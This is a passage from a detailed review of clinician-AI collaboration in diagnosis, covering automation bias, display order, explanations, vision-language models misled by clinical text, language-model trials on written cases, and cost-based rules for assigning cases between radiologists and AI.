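The AI's 80% accuracy affects how to read the result, because participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. Suppose a clinician rejects 10% of correct advice and follows 30% of wrong advice. Over 50 cases, the clinician would make four errors by rejecting correct advice (out of 40 chances) and three by following wrong advice (out of 10). Rejecting correct advice causes more errors in total, even though the clinician is three times as likely to err when the advice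 is wrong. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same clinician would make three errors by rejecting correct advice and six by following wrong advice.

The trial shows that when an AI system is fairly accurate, clinicians can make more errors by rejecting a small share of its correct advice than by accepting a larger share of its mistakes. It does not show that clinicians in general should trust AI more. How often the AI is wrong could also explain why rejecting good advice seems to be the main problem in some experiments and accepting bad advice in others, since some researchers choose cases specifically because the AI gets them wrong.

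Gaube and colleagues found that the annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and that the benefit was greatest for difficult scans with a bleed. According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. At that odds ratio, a reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 88% of the time. The odds ratio covers only correct advice, so it leaves out any harm from a convincing mark in the wrong place. Participants did not read significantly faster.

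### AI advice before or after a first reading

Radiologists are often advised to form an opinion before looking at anyone else's, and hospitals can build this into their software. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. One group saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other had to record provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the predictions.

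| | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Higher, whether the AI was right or wrong | Lower, whether the AI was right or wrong |
| Use of the advice | Some anchoring on the AI, but little for critical findings | Participants rarely changed their first answer |
| Asking a colleague after disagreeing with the AI | More likely | Less likely |
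| Opinion of the AI | More useful | Less useful |
| Time taken | About the same | About the same |

Participants who made their own reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to accept that advice, whether it was right or wrong. The other group agreed with the AI more but did only marginally better, because it also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Its advantage should have been considerably larger, given that the AI was more accurate than the participants. The experiment had too few participants, split between two groups, to estimate the difference precisely.

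The X-rays were also unusually hard, because Fogliato and colleagues chose many that the expert labellers had disagreed about. This makes anchoring easier to detect but probably exaggerates how often it matters. Answers were judged against the majority view of those 10 to 13 experts, so an answer could count as an error even if nearly half of them agreed with it.

The drop in requests for a second opinion is an unexpected drawback, because a disagreement with the AI is a good reason to ask a colleague. Participants who had already committed to an answer may have felt more certain of it or been less willing to reopen the case.

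In the seven clinical case studies described earlier, clinicians always answered before seeing the AI's advice, and mostly gave it too little weight. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals and several of the same tasks, used the same order and reports a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was the more common and more harmful problem. Some of this automation neglect may come from answering first rather than from a general distrust of AI. Neither set of studies had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much.

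People may also rely more on AI if they see its explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports this finding from a skin disease study of several kinds of AI explanation. The researchers suggest asking users to commit to a hypothesis first. That makes sense if the main danger is accepting the AI's errors, but it could be a mistake if the AI is usually right and clinicians already ignore it too often.

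Whether or not recording a first answer improves the final one, it shows what the clinician would have said alone. The hospital needs to know this to measure how often overrides are right. The pulmonary embolism data don't include first answers. Radiologists had usually opened the scan by the time the alert arrived, but nobody had asked them to write down what they thought.

### What an explanation can add

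An explanation is useful to a clinician if it helps them tell correct predictions from wrong ones or directs them to evidence they can check for themselves. Many explanations do neither very well.

Suppose the AI flags 100 chest X-rays and is right about 80 of them. It also shows a heat map of the areas that most affected its prediction. The heat map might fall on the lungs or elsewhere:

| | Heat map on the lungs | Heat map elsewhere |
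|---|---|---|
| Weak explanation: correct flags | 72 | 8 |
| Weak explanation: wrong flags | 16 | 4 |
| Strong explanation: correct flags | 72 | 8 |
| Strong explanation: wrong flags | 4 | 16 |

With the weak explanation, a flag is right 82% of the time if the heat map is on the lungs and 67% of the time if it is elsewhere. If wrongly accepting a flag is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a clinician who knows only this should accept the flag in both cases, so the explanation doesn't change the decision. With the strong explanation, the figures are 95% and 33%, and the clinician should reject a flag if the heat map is not on the lungs.

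In practice, clinicians rarely know how often an AI system's heat maps look reasonable when its predictions are right compared with when they are wrong. If a heat map highlights the lungs, they may trust the prediction more because the highlighted area looks reasonable, even when wrong predictions come with equally reasonable heat maps.

Experiments on adding explanations to AI predictions have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In the skin disease study, clinicians did best with the prediction alone, although explanations helped people without medical training, mostly by making them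 more likely to defer to the AI.

By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain did not depend on their experience. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, studied AI estimates of the age of a pregnancy, with explanations based on typical example images, and found that clinicians varied in how they responded.

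The results may conflict because some explanations are easier to check than others. An annotation on a CT scan marks a spot where the reader can look for blood, while a heat map that covers half a lung gives the reader little to check. This fits the brain CT trial and the failure of explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task.

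### Highlighting what people miss

Even an accurate explanation may contain only information clinicians already have. If the AI's prediction is driven by a large opacity that the radiologist has already seen, highlighting the opacity may encourage her to count the same evidence twice.

Guo and colleagues, whose measure of complementary information appeared earlier, designed a type of explanation called ILIV-SHAP to deal with this. It extends SHAP, a standard technique that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose an AI system values a house at $50,000 above average, and SHAP attributes $40,000 of that to its size and $10,000 to a feature that most buyers can't interpret. Buyers already account for size, so the $40,000 figure is of little use to them.

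ILIV-SHAP instead divides up the improvement that the AI's prediction offers over what someone could work out from the person's judgement alone. A feature gets credit only if it contributes to that improvement. In the house example, most of the credit would go to the second feature. On a chest X-ray, the method would similarly highlight a faint sign that radiologists tend to overlook rather than the obvious opacity.

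The house-price experiment described earlier used this highlighting. It made the AI system with more complementary information more helpful and the other system less helpful. Highlighting new information seems to work better when there is more of it, and may distract people when there is little.

The participants were crowdworkers, members of the public paid for small online tasks, so the result may not apply to clinicians. Most crowdworkers know little about valuing houses and may have obvious gaps in their knowledge, such as a feature they can't interpret. Radiologists have fewer such gaps, and those gaps differ from one radiologist to the next, so a method that estimates what the average radiologist misses could highlight something a particular radiologist has already seen.

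Medical images pose a further difficulty because they consist of pixels rather than a list of named features like the one that describes a house. Someone would have to turn the pixels of an X-ray into findings that a radiologist recognises before the display could show which ones were new.

### Comparison images

Another approach is to help clinicians check the AI's diagnosis for themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of the same condition. The clinician compares them with the patient's film and decides whether the diagnosis fits.

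The experiment involved 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each used a list of 14 options to diagnose 12 chest X-rays, three under each of four conditions. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI diagnosed two thirds of them correctly.

| Assistance | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
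| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images did best when the AI was right, but they led the plain diagnosis by five points, with a standard error of about six points on each figure, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage was larger among physicians who were unsure of their answer (about 30% accuracy, compared with 15% for the plain diagnosis), but that result comes from even fewer readings.

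None of the displays made physicians noticeably better at catching the AI's errors. Physicians did no worse with wrong advice than with no advice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they ignored it. The films the AI got wrong were so hard that physicians got about three quarters of them wrong even without AI. Many could have switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's without any change in accuracy.

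Weighting the two columns by how often the AI was right gives physicians an overall accuracy of about 55% with comparison images, 52% with the plain diagnosis and 38% without AI. Comparison images may therefore have helped slightly more than the plain diagnosis did, but even with them, physicians were well below the AI's own accuracy of 67%.

The images might not help much in detecting errors because they show what the predicted disease usually looks like, and would look much the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. To catch an error, the clinician has to notice that the images don't match the patient's film. The images could help a doctor who rarely sees the condition, but an experienced radiologist already knows what it looks like.

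### Showing when the AI is reliable

A display can also show clinicians how much to trust each prediction. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists might have lost less accuracy if the display had warned them to rely on their own reading when the AI was uncertain.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. The system classifies each case as a reliable positive prediction, a reliable negative prediction, or uncertain. In uncertain cases, it suggests that radiologists use their own judgement.

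| Reading condition | Sensitivity | Share of negative readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with reliability zones | 95% (93% in the article's summary) | 94.6% |

These are large gains, but specificity and AUC did not change significantly. If the zones made radiologists much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, AUC should have risen too. The zones may instead have lowered the radiologists' threshold for suspecting cancer. That would cause more false alarms, but a small study could fail to detect the increase, and Bahl has called for larger studies.

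The study must also have included a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would, because about a third of the women whose mammograms readers working without AI called negative had cancer. In ordinary screening, false alarms would be far more common relative to cancers, and radiologists might soon learn to discount the positive zone as well.

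## When the AI also reads the clinical history

Most of the AI systems described so far use only an image, so the radiologist had evidence they lacked. Newer systems can also use the reason for the request, vital signs, old reports and earlier scans. This extra evidence should make them more accurate on their own. But the clinician already has much of it, so the AI's evidence may overlap more with the clinician's, and a system could become much more accurate without becoming much more useful to the clinician.

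### What each input adds to the AI

*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) measured the gain from each input separately. The researchers trained versions of one system to predict 26 diagnostic labels on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection that Guo and colleagues also used. The inputs included vital signs from emergency department triage.

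| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Vital signs only | 0.580 |
| Reason for the request only | 0.745 |
| One X-ray view | 0.837 |
| All X-ray views | 0.859 |
| All views and the reason for the request | 0.903 |
| All views, the reason for the request and vital signs | 0.916 |

Including the reason for the request improved performance twice as much as including the extra views, and vital signs added a little more. The reason for the request also raised mean average precision, a measure better suited to rare findings, from 0.39 to 0.55.

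As in some of the reader studies, part of this gain may reflect closer agreement with the diagnostic standard rather than better diagnosis. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the radiologists normally had the request when writing the reports.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a firmer standard, because a radiologist confirmed the main finding on each of its 240 chest X-rays. The study tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Each model had to choose one of twelve answers. Their average accuracy was 24% with the X-ray alone, 30% with the original request added and 33% with the patient's previous report added. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, scored 30%, 37% and 41% under the same three conditions.

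Adding the previous X-ray did not help, although radiologists routinely compare new films with old ones. With it, the models averaged 23%, compared with 8% for guessing. They may be unable to compare two films. They were poor at reading even one, so text had a lot of room to improve their answers. Neither study tested laboratory results separately.

Models can also rely entirely on the text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time with the image alone, 83% with the text alone and 83% with both. The paper describes the text in one place as the patient's indication and history, and in another as a report that includes the findings, which would have contained the answer.

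GPT-5 may have combined the image and the text well even though adding the image did not improve its accuracy. Suppose each gave an independent yes-or-no answer, with those accuracies. The text would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 and the image about 2, so whenever they disagreed, the text would be more likely to be right. The best possible accuracy would then be 83%, the same as with the text alone. If the image prediction were a probability instead, accuracy could be higher, because a very confident prediction could outweigh the text.

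A model can also score relatively well without any clinical evidence. In Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a medical model given only the text of yes-or-no questions got 55.3% right, more than two models that also had the X-ray. Four other systems did use the image, but when the researchers swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer, those systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

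### Clinical history that shows in the image

An AI system that receives only the image can still repeat information from the clinical history, because some of that history is visible in the image. A chest drain on an X-ray shows that doctors are already treating the patient, often for a collapsed lung. A system that has learned to associate drains with collapsed lungs will score well on these patients without giving their doctors any new information.

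Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, looked for this kind of overlap using discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. They trained models to predict the findings on a patient's next X-ray from those summaries alone, and the summaries often contained enough information to do so. For instance, the words "clavicle" and "rib" helped predict a fracture.

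They then matched each patient who had a finding with a patient who did not have it but whose old notes indicated about the same probability of it. The history therefore could not help anyone tell the two apart. Image-only systems were substantially less accurate on the matched patients than on the full test set.

This suggests that part of the systems' usual accuracy comes from information already in the notes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop may also occur because matching selects healthy patients with high-risk histories, whose X-rays may be harder to tell from those of sick patients. For example, a patient with heart failure may have an abnormal-looking X-ray even when their condition is stable.

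How much the AI's information overlaps with the clinician's depends on what the clinician knows, which is often less than the record contains. A radiologist with a queue of films will rarely read five old discharge summaries for each one. If an AI system finds a relevant line in one of those summaries, that line is new evidence to the radiologist. The system would help most by showing the line itself, since a single probability would mix it with evidence the radiologist already had.

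### One misleading note, two readers

If the clinician and the AI read the same note, an error in it can mislead both. The earlier experiments with false histories showed that radiologists are vulnerable to this. Lee and colleagues tested the AI side by having a radiologist rewrite the text so that it pointed to a different but plausible finding. They also tried an X-ray from another patient, and an arrow pointing to the wrong place on the film. The table covers only cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone, and averages the ten models:

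| Added to the X-ray | Correct answers lost with the genuine version | Correct answers lost with the misleading version | Share of the latter that became the suggested wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| Previous report | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Draft report on the current film | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Previous X-ray | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow on the film | 42% | 62% | 17% |

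A misleading request made 46% of the models' correct answers wrong, but a genuine one made 31% wrong, so perhaps a third of the losses came from the misleading content. The rest reflect the models' instability, since many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any change to the input could upset. Some genuine requests may also have pointed away from the main finding.

The last column is better evidence that text misled the models, because when misleading text changed an answer, the new answer was usually the one the text suggested. Misleading images also changed answers, but mostly to something else. The draft report was the most harmful, which matters for hospitals that plan to have one AI system write a draft and another check it. The models could not abstain. In a small trial, a prompt that alerted GPT-5.5 to possible conflicts reduced the effect.

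Restrepo and colleagues paired each X-ray with text from a patient whose diagnosis was the opposite. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, almost exactly the 17% it would have scored by ignoring the image. Swapping the image and keeping the text lowered accuracy by only one point. Following the text is sensible when the text is usually right, but it offers no protection if someone attaches the wrong patient's notes.

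Irrelevant text did much less harm to the strongest models. Adding five unrelated reports, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, lowered GPT-5's score from 86% to 84% and lowered the score of MedGemma 1.5, a smaller medical model, from 85% to 71%.

Clinical context does not reliably help people either. In *CheXthought* (2026), human readers interpreted chest X-rays and wrote down their reasoning. For 25,666 films, at least one reader mentioned the clinical context and at least one did not. Readers who mentioned it were more accurate on 29.4% of these films and less accurate on 26.7%, a small net benefit. The context may not have caused all of these differences, because readers chose whether to use it and two readers of the same film often differ anyway.

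To see how a shared note could create shared errors, suppose that 50 of 1,000 scan requests suggest the wrong diagnosis. A radiologist errs in 40% of those cases and 10% of the others, making 115 errors in all. Two AI systems are just as accurate overall. One reads only the image, and errs in 11.5% of cases whatever the request says. The other reads the request and errs at the same rates as the radiologist:

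| | Radiologist's errors | Repeated by the image-only AI | Repeated by the AI that reads the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 misleading requests | 20 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 950 other requests | 95 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Total | 115 | 13.2 | 17.5 |

Shared errors rise by about a third overall, but more than triple among the misleading requests. In those cases the AI and the radiologist would probably also make the same wrong diagnosis, and the radiologist would take the agreement as confirmation.

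No published experiment seems to have given a clinician and an AI system the same misleading note and counted the errors they share. Such a study would randomly assign correct and misleading notes to cases, collect the two diagnoses separately, and count how often both matched the one the note suggested. Until someone runs it, a hospital could have its system make one prediction from the image alone and another from the image and the history together. If the two differed greatly, the radiologist would know that the second depends heavily on the history.

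### Doctors and language models on written cases

Outside radiology, most experiments give the physician and a language model the same written case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial mentioned at the start, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and access to it made little difference to physicians' scores. In late 2023, fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, using either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

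Physicians with GPT-4 scored about two percentage points higher than physicians without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. The model's own score is much less certain because it comes from three runs through the six cases. The comparison also favoured the model because the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for its solo runs, while the physicians received no training in how to question it.

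The 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working together would help, using the same cases and scoring. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and comment on both. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's analysis before answering or only after giving their own first answer.

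| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional references only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median. Physicians did clearly better using the AI in either way than using conventional references, but neither way beat the AI alone, so the trial found no complementary performance. The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so their seven-point gain includes any benefit from thinking about the case again.

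Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, since ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but nobody randomised physicians between the two designs. The second trial also took place a year later, with participants who had more experience with such tools.

The three-point difference between seeing the AI's advice first and seeing it second could be due to chance, but the group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One explanation is that people follow the advice more when they see it at once, as they did in the study of veterinary radiologists, and this helps when the AI performs better than they do.

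The AI's second opinions were also less independent when it had received the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the AI had received the physician's answer, compared with 3% where it had not, even though they had told the model to do its own analysis. A safer design would have the AI analyse the case without the physician's answer and keep the result hidden until the physician has answered.

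Physicians sometimes corrected the AI as well. One noticed that it had said a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, though that is below the usual cutoff. But when physicians assessed a case first and then saw the AI's output, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Other trials broadly agree with this one. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in meta-analyses published in 2026, clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than unassisted clinicians on several diagnostic measures. The effects vary widely, and the meta-analyses warn of bias and unpublished negative results.

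### Supporting citations

A language model can cite guidelines or textbooks so that physicians can check its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

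The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to adopt the AI's answer, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

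The AI was usually right in these disagreements, so the fall in resistance from 92% to 35% is less alarming than it looks. When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians gained 93 correct answers by switching and lost 15. When no citation did, they were more careful and lost only two, but they also passed up 33 correct answers from the AI. The counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time.

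Copying everything would remove the physician's check on the AI, and a supporting citation is a weak check. In the questions that three physicians rated, about 85% of the AI's correct answers had a citation that at least two of them considered supportive, but so did about 46% of its wrong answers. A supportive citation therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 for a correct answer, while the absence of one is more informative, with a ratio of about 0.27. A display could therefore warn physicians when the sources do not support the answer.

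### Rare diseases and confident mistakes

AI should help more when a physician has never seen the disease. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called RaDaR on case reports and synthetic cases of rare diseases. They then randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases using either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, and 76 finished the trial.

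Without help, both groups correctly diagnosed 12% or 13% of cases. The control group reached 28.0% with internet search, and the other group reached 49.4% with RaDaR and internet search. The difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32), and the two groups took about the same time. Physicians in this trial lacked knowledge that the model could supply, which may be why the gain was much larger than in the trials on more familiar diseases.

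The physicians also rated their confidence after each case. Among wrong diagnoses, 65.9% came with high or very high confidence in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the control group. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes but more confident ones:

| Per 100 cases | Internet search alone | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong diagnoses with high confidence | 20 | 33 |
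| Other wrong diagnoses | 52 | 17 |

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis are likely to order another test or refer the patient, but they may start the wrong treatment if they are confident in a wrong diagnosis. The overall effect on patients depends on how often this happens, and the trial did not follow any patients. The confidence analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

Confidence also rose with AI assistance in other studies. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists became significantly more confident with GPT-4, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The model's responses contained invented information 7.4% of the time. Nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

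### What written cases leave out

In these written-case trials, the physician and the AI had the same facts about the patient, so the physician could contribute only knowledge and judgement. In a clinic, the physician would also know what they had seen, heard or felt, and the AI would have this information only if the physician wrote it down.

Much of the diagnostic work is already done when a clinician writes up a case. Goh and colleagues' cases came from real patients, but clinicians had selected and summarised the facts. The researchers also replaced some terms that would have given the answer away, such as "livedo reticularis", which became "purple, red, lacy rash". A doctor with a real patient has to notice the rash, realise that it matters and describe it. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage with written cases because their training text includes many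 similar ones.

The summary's quality limits what the AI can do with it. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 thirty short cases, first with only the patient's history and then with examination findings and test results added. It diagnosed 23 correctly from the history alone and 28 with all the information. They note that older research on physicians also found that about 80% of diagnoses came from the history.

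Several of the seven failures involved something missing from the history. In a case of appendicitis, the history left out whether the pain had moved, and GPT-4 diagnosed a stomach infection. In a case of middle ear infection, the history included no ear symptoms. A doctor in the room could have asked about both. But a doctor who did not think to ask would give the AI the same incomplete history, and both might then make the same mistake even if everything in the notes was true.

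RaDaR's results show how much a summary can lose. Some diagnostic tools for rare diseases work from a coded list of the patient's abnormalities instead of the full record. When Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR only such a list, the share of patients whose disease appeared among its top five suggestions fell sharply at all three hospitals:

| Hospital | Full record | Coded list only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 67% | 35% |
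| Xuanwu | 73% | 29% |
| Xijing | 84% | 56% |

Part of the loss came from errors in producing the codes, and part from details that the codes could not express.

Tests on real records also suggest that making a diagnosis from a complete record is easier than carrying out the investigation. Bokov and colleagues describe a study of 2,400 real cases in which Hager and colleagues tested whether language models could name the disease, gather information, interpret laboratory results and follow guidelines. High diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance on the other tasks.

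Chen and colleagues followed the records of 113 patients with rare diseases through their hospital visits. At each visit, RaDaR suggested up to ten diagnoses based on the notes so far. In 61% of patients, its list included the correct disease before any doctor recorded suspecting it, on average almost two months earlier. This comparison favors the AI because doctors may consider a disease without writing it down, and because they would have had to investigate up to nine wrong suggestions at every visit.

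The same records give a rough idea of which new information helped. Each additional imaging result or procedure raised the odds that RaDaR would go from a wrong answer to the right one by 15%. New symptoms, laboratory results and other information had no statistically significant effect. Questioning and examining patients can still matter, because doctors use what they learn to choose scans and procedures. When the AI receives the result of a well-chosen biopsy, it also benefits from the reasoning that led the doctor to order it.

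## Dividing cases between clinicians and AI

A hospital could let the AI decide some cases alone, send others to a clinician who never sees the AI's prediction, and have the two work together only on the rest. Such a delegation rule could help when clinicians misuse predictions. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did this when they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, even though both came from the same film.

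### Choosing who decides each case

Agarwal and colleagues use the AI prediction to choose between AI alone, radiologist alone and radiologist with AI. The best option is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × expected diagnostic loss + cost of the radiologist's time

The diagnostic loss counts a miss as 1 and a false alarm as a fraction of that, about one half for the median radiologist. The dollar cost of a miss is m. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, roughly what the researchers paid, and the AI prediction is free. A reading costs the same with or without the prediction, because radiologists take about as long either way.

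In this made-up example, the AI's predictions are calibrated, and the radiologist is slightly worse than the AI on the easy film and better on the hard one:

| AI prediction | Who decides | Expected loss | Total cost if a miss costs $100 | Total cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI alone | 0.050 | $5 | $50 |
| 5% | Radiologist alone | 0.060 | $16 | $70 |
| 5% | Radiologist with AI | 0.055 | $15.50 | $65 |
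| 40% | AI alone | 0.30 | $30 | $300 |
| 40% | Radiologist alone | 0.22 | $32 | $230 |
| 40% | Radiologist with AI | 0.25 | $35 | $260 |

If a miss costs $100, the AI should decide both films. If it costs $1,000, the hard film should go to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's prediction.

No radiologist is worth paying if a miss costs too little. With these error costs, a calibrated AI's expected loss per film is at most one third of the cost of a miss, and it reaches that maximum when its prediction is exactly at the decision threshold. Even a perfect radiologist can't save more than that, so one who charges $10 per film isn't worth paying unless a miss costs at least $30.

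If radiologists followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs, the hospital would have no reason to choose "radiologist alone" in this table, because seeing the AI's prediction could not make their decisions worse on average. The hospital would only have to decide whether their reading was worth $10. Real radiologists can do worse with the prediction, so hiding it from them can make sense.

### Results for airspace opacity

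Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment to estimate the loss from each option at every level of AI prediction, and then varied the cost of a miss. They report the results mainly for airspace opacity. When a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, whether the alternative is an ideal reasoner or a real radiologist.

As misses become more expensive, the best division of cases for ideal reasoners diverges from the best division for actual radiologists. At $10,000 per miss, if the humans were ideal reasoners, the AI alone would decide the 21% of cases in which they would only repeat its decision, and the other 79% would go to a human with AI. With radiologists as they actually behaved, humans take part in 51% of cases when a miss is costly enough, but they work without the AI in most of those, so assisted readings make up at most about a quarter of all cases.

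An unaided radiologist spends 2.8 minutes on each patient and incurs a loss equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 cases, which is about the same as the combined loss from five misses and fifteen false alarms. The delegation rule with the lowest diagnostic loss reduces this loss and saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time, since they read only about half of the films. The gains over always giving radiologists the AI are similar.

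The results hardly change when the researchers charge $3.60 per minute for the time each option takes instead of a flat $10. But few patients had AI predictions above 80%, so the estimates for them are unreliable. Picking the best of three estimated options also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because an option can look best by luck.

Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time, which suits a patient whose doctor has a single question. A radiologist who opens a film to check the heart will also see the lungs, so having the AI rule out an opacity saves no time unless it can also answer the other questions about the film. If the AI could decide each of two findings without a radiologist in 49% of cases, and the two were independent, only 24% of films would need no radiologist.

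Assessing an opacity correctly may not be enough to make the diagnosis. In the opening example, the patient's cough was needed to help distinguish pus from blood. A rule that assigns cases based only on the AI's confidence about the opacity could keep the case from the clinician who knows about the cough.

### A second analysis of the same radiologists

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, tested a more flexible rule on part of the same data. They used readings by the 159 radiologists in Design 1, excluding readings made with clinical history, and trained a neural network to predict how well each of the three options would do on a given X-ray, based on the image as well as the AI prediction. They trained it on X-rays from 259 patients, and it then chose an option for 65 other patients.

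The researchers scored each option as one minus its estimate's deviation from the panel's verdict, and subtracted a penalty whenever a radiologist took part. With a penalty of 0.02, a radiologist's reading is worthwhile only if it brings the estimate at least two percentage points closer to the verdict.

| Cost of a reading | Finding | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
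| 0 | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 65 | 0 | 0 |

For opacities, the network's assignments resemble Agarwal and colleagues' result, with radiologists mostly working without AI when they take part. For abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, the network tended to assign cases to radiologists with AI when their time was treated as costing nothing. On the test films, the rule involved a radiologist in 78% of cases for this finding but scored 0.768, the same as the AI alone.

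Gao and colleagues compare their rule with the best single option applied to all films, which was the radiologist with AI when radiologists' time was not counted. The rule's average score was 0.025 higher. A much simpler policy, using radiologists with AI for opacities and the AI alone for the other finding, would have achieved about half of that gain.

The scoring method is a bigger problem. The panel identified these two findings in only about 15% of cases, so a system that reported 0% for every film would score about 0.85, higher than the rule's average of 0.78. A hospital that assigned cases to maximise this score could reward whoever gave the lowest probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues' delegation analysis avoids this by scoring decisions, and it penalises misses more than false alarms.

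### Showing the prediction only some of the time

Radiologists in the experiment benefited from AI predictions below 20%, so withholding every prediction would remove some that help. A display could show only those below 20%.

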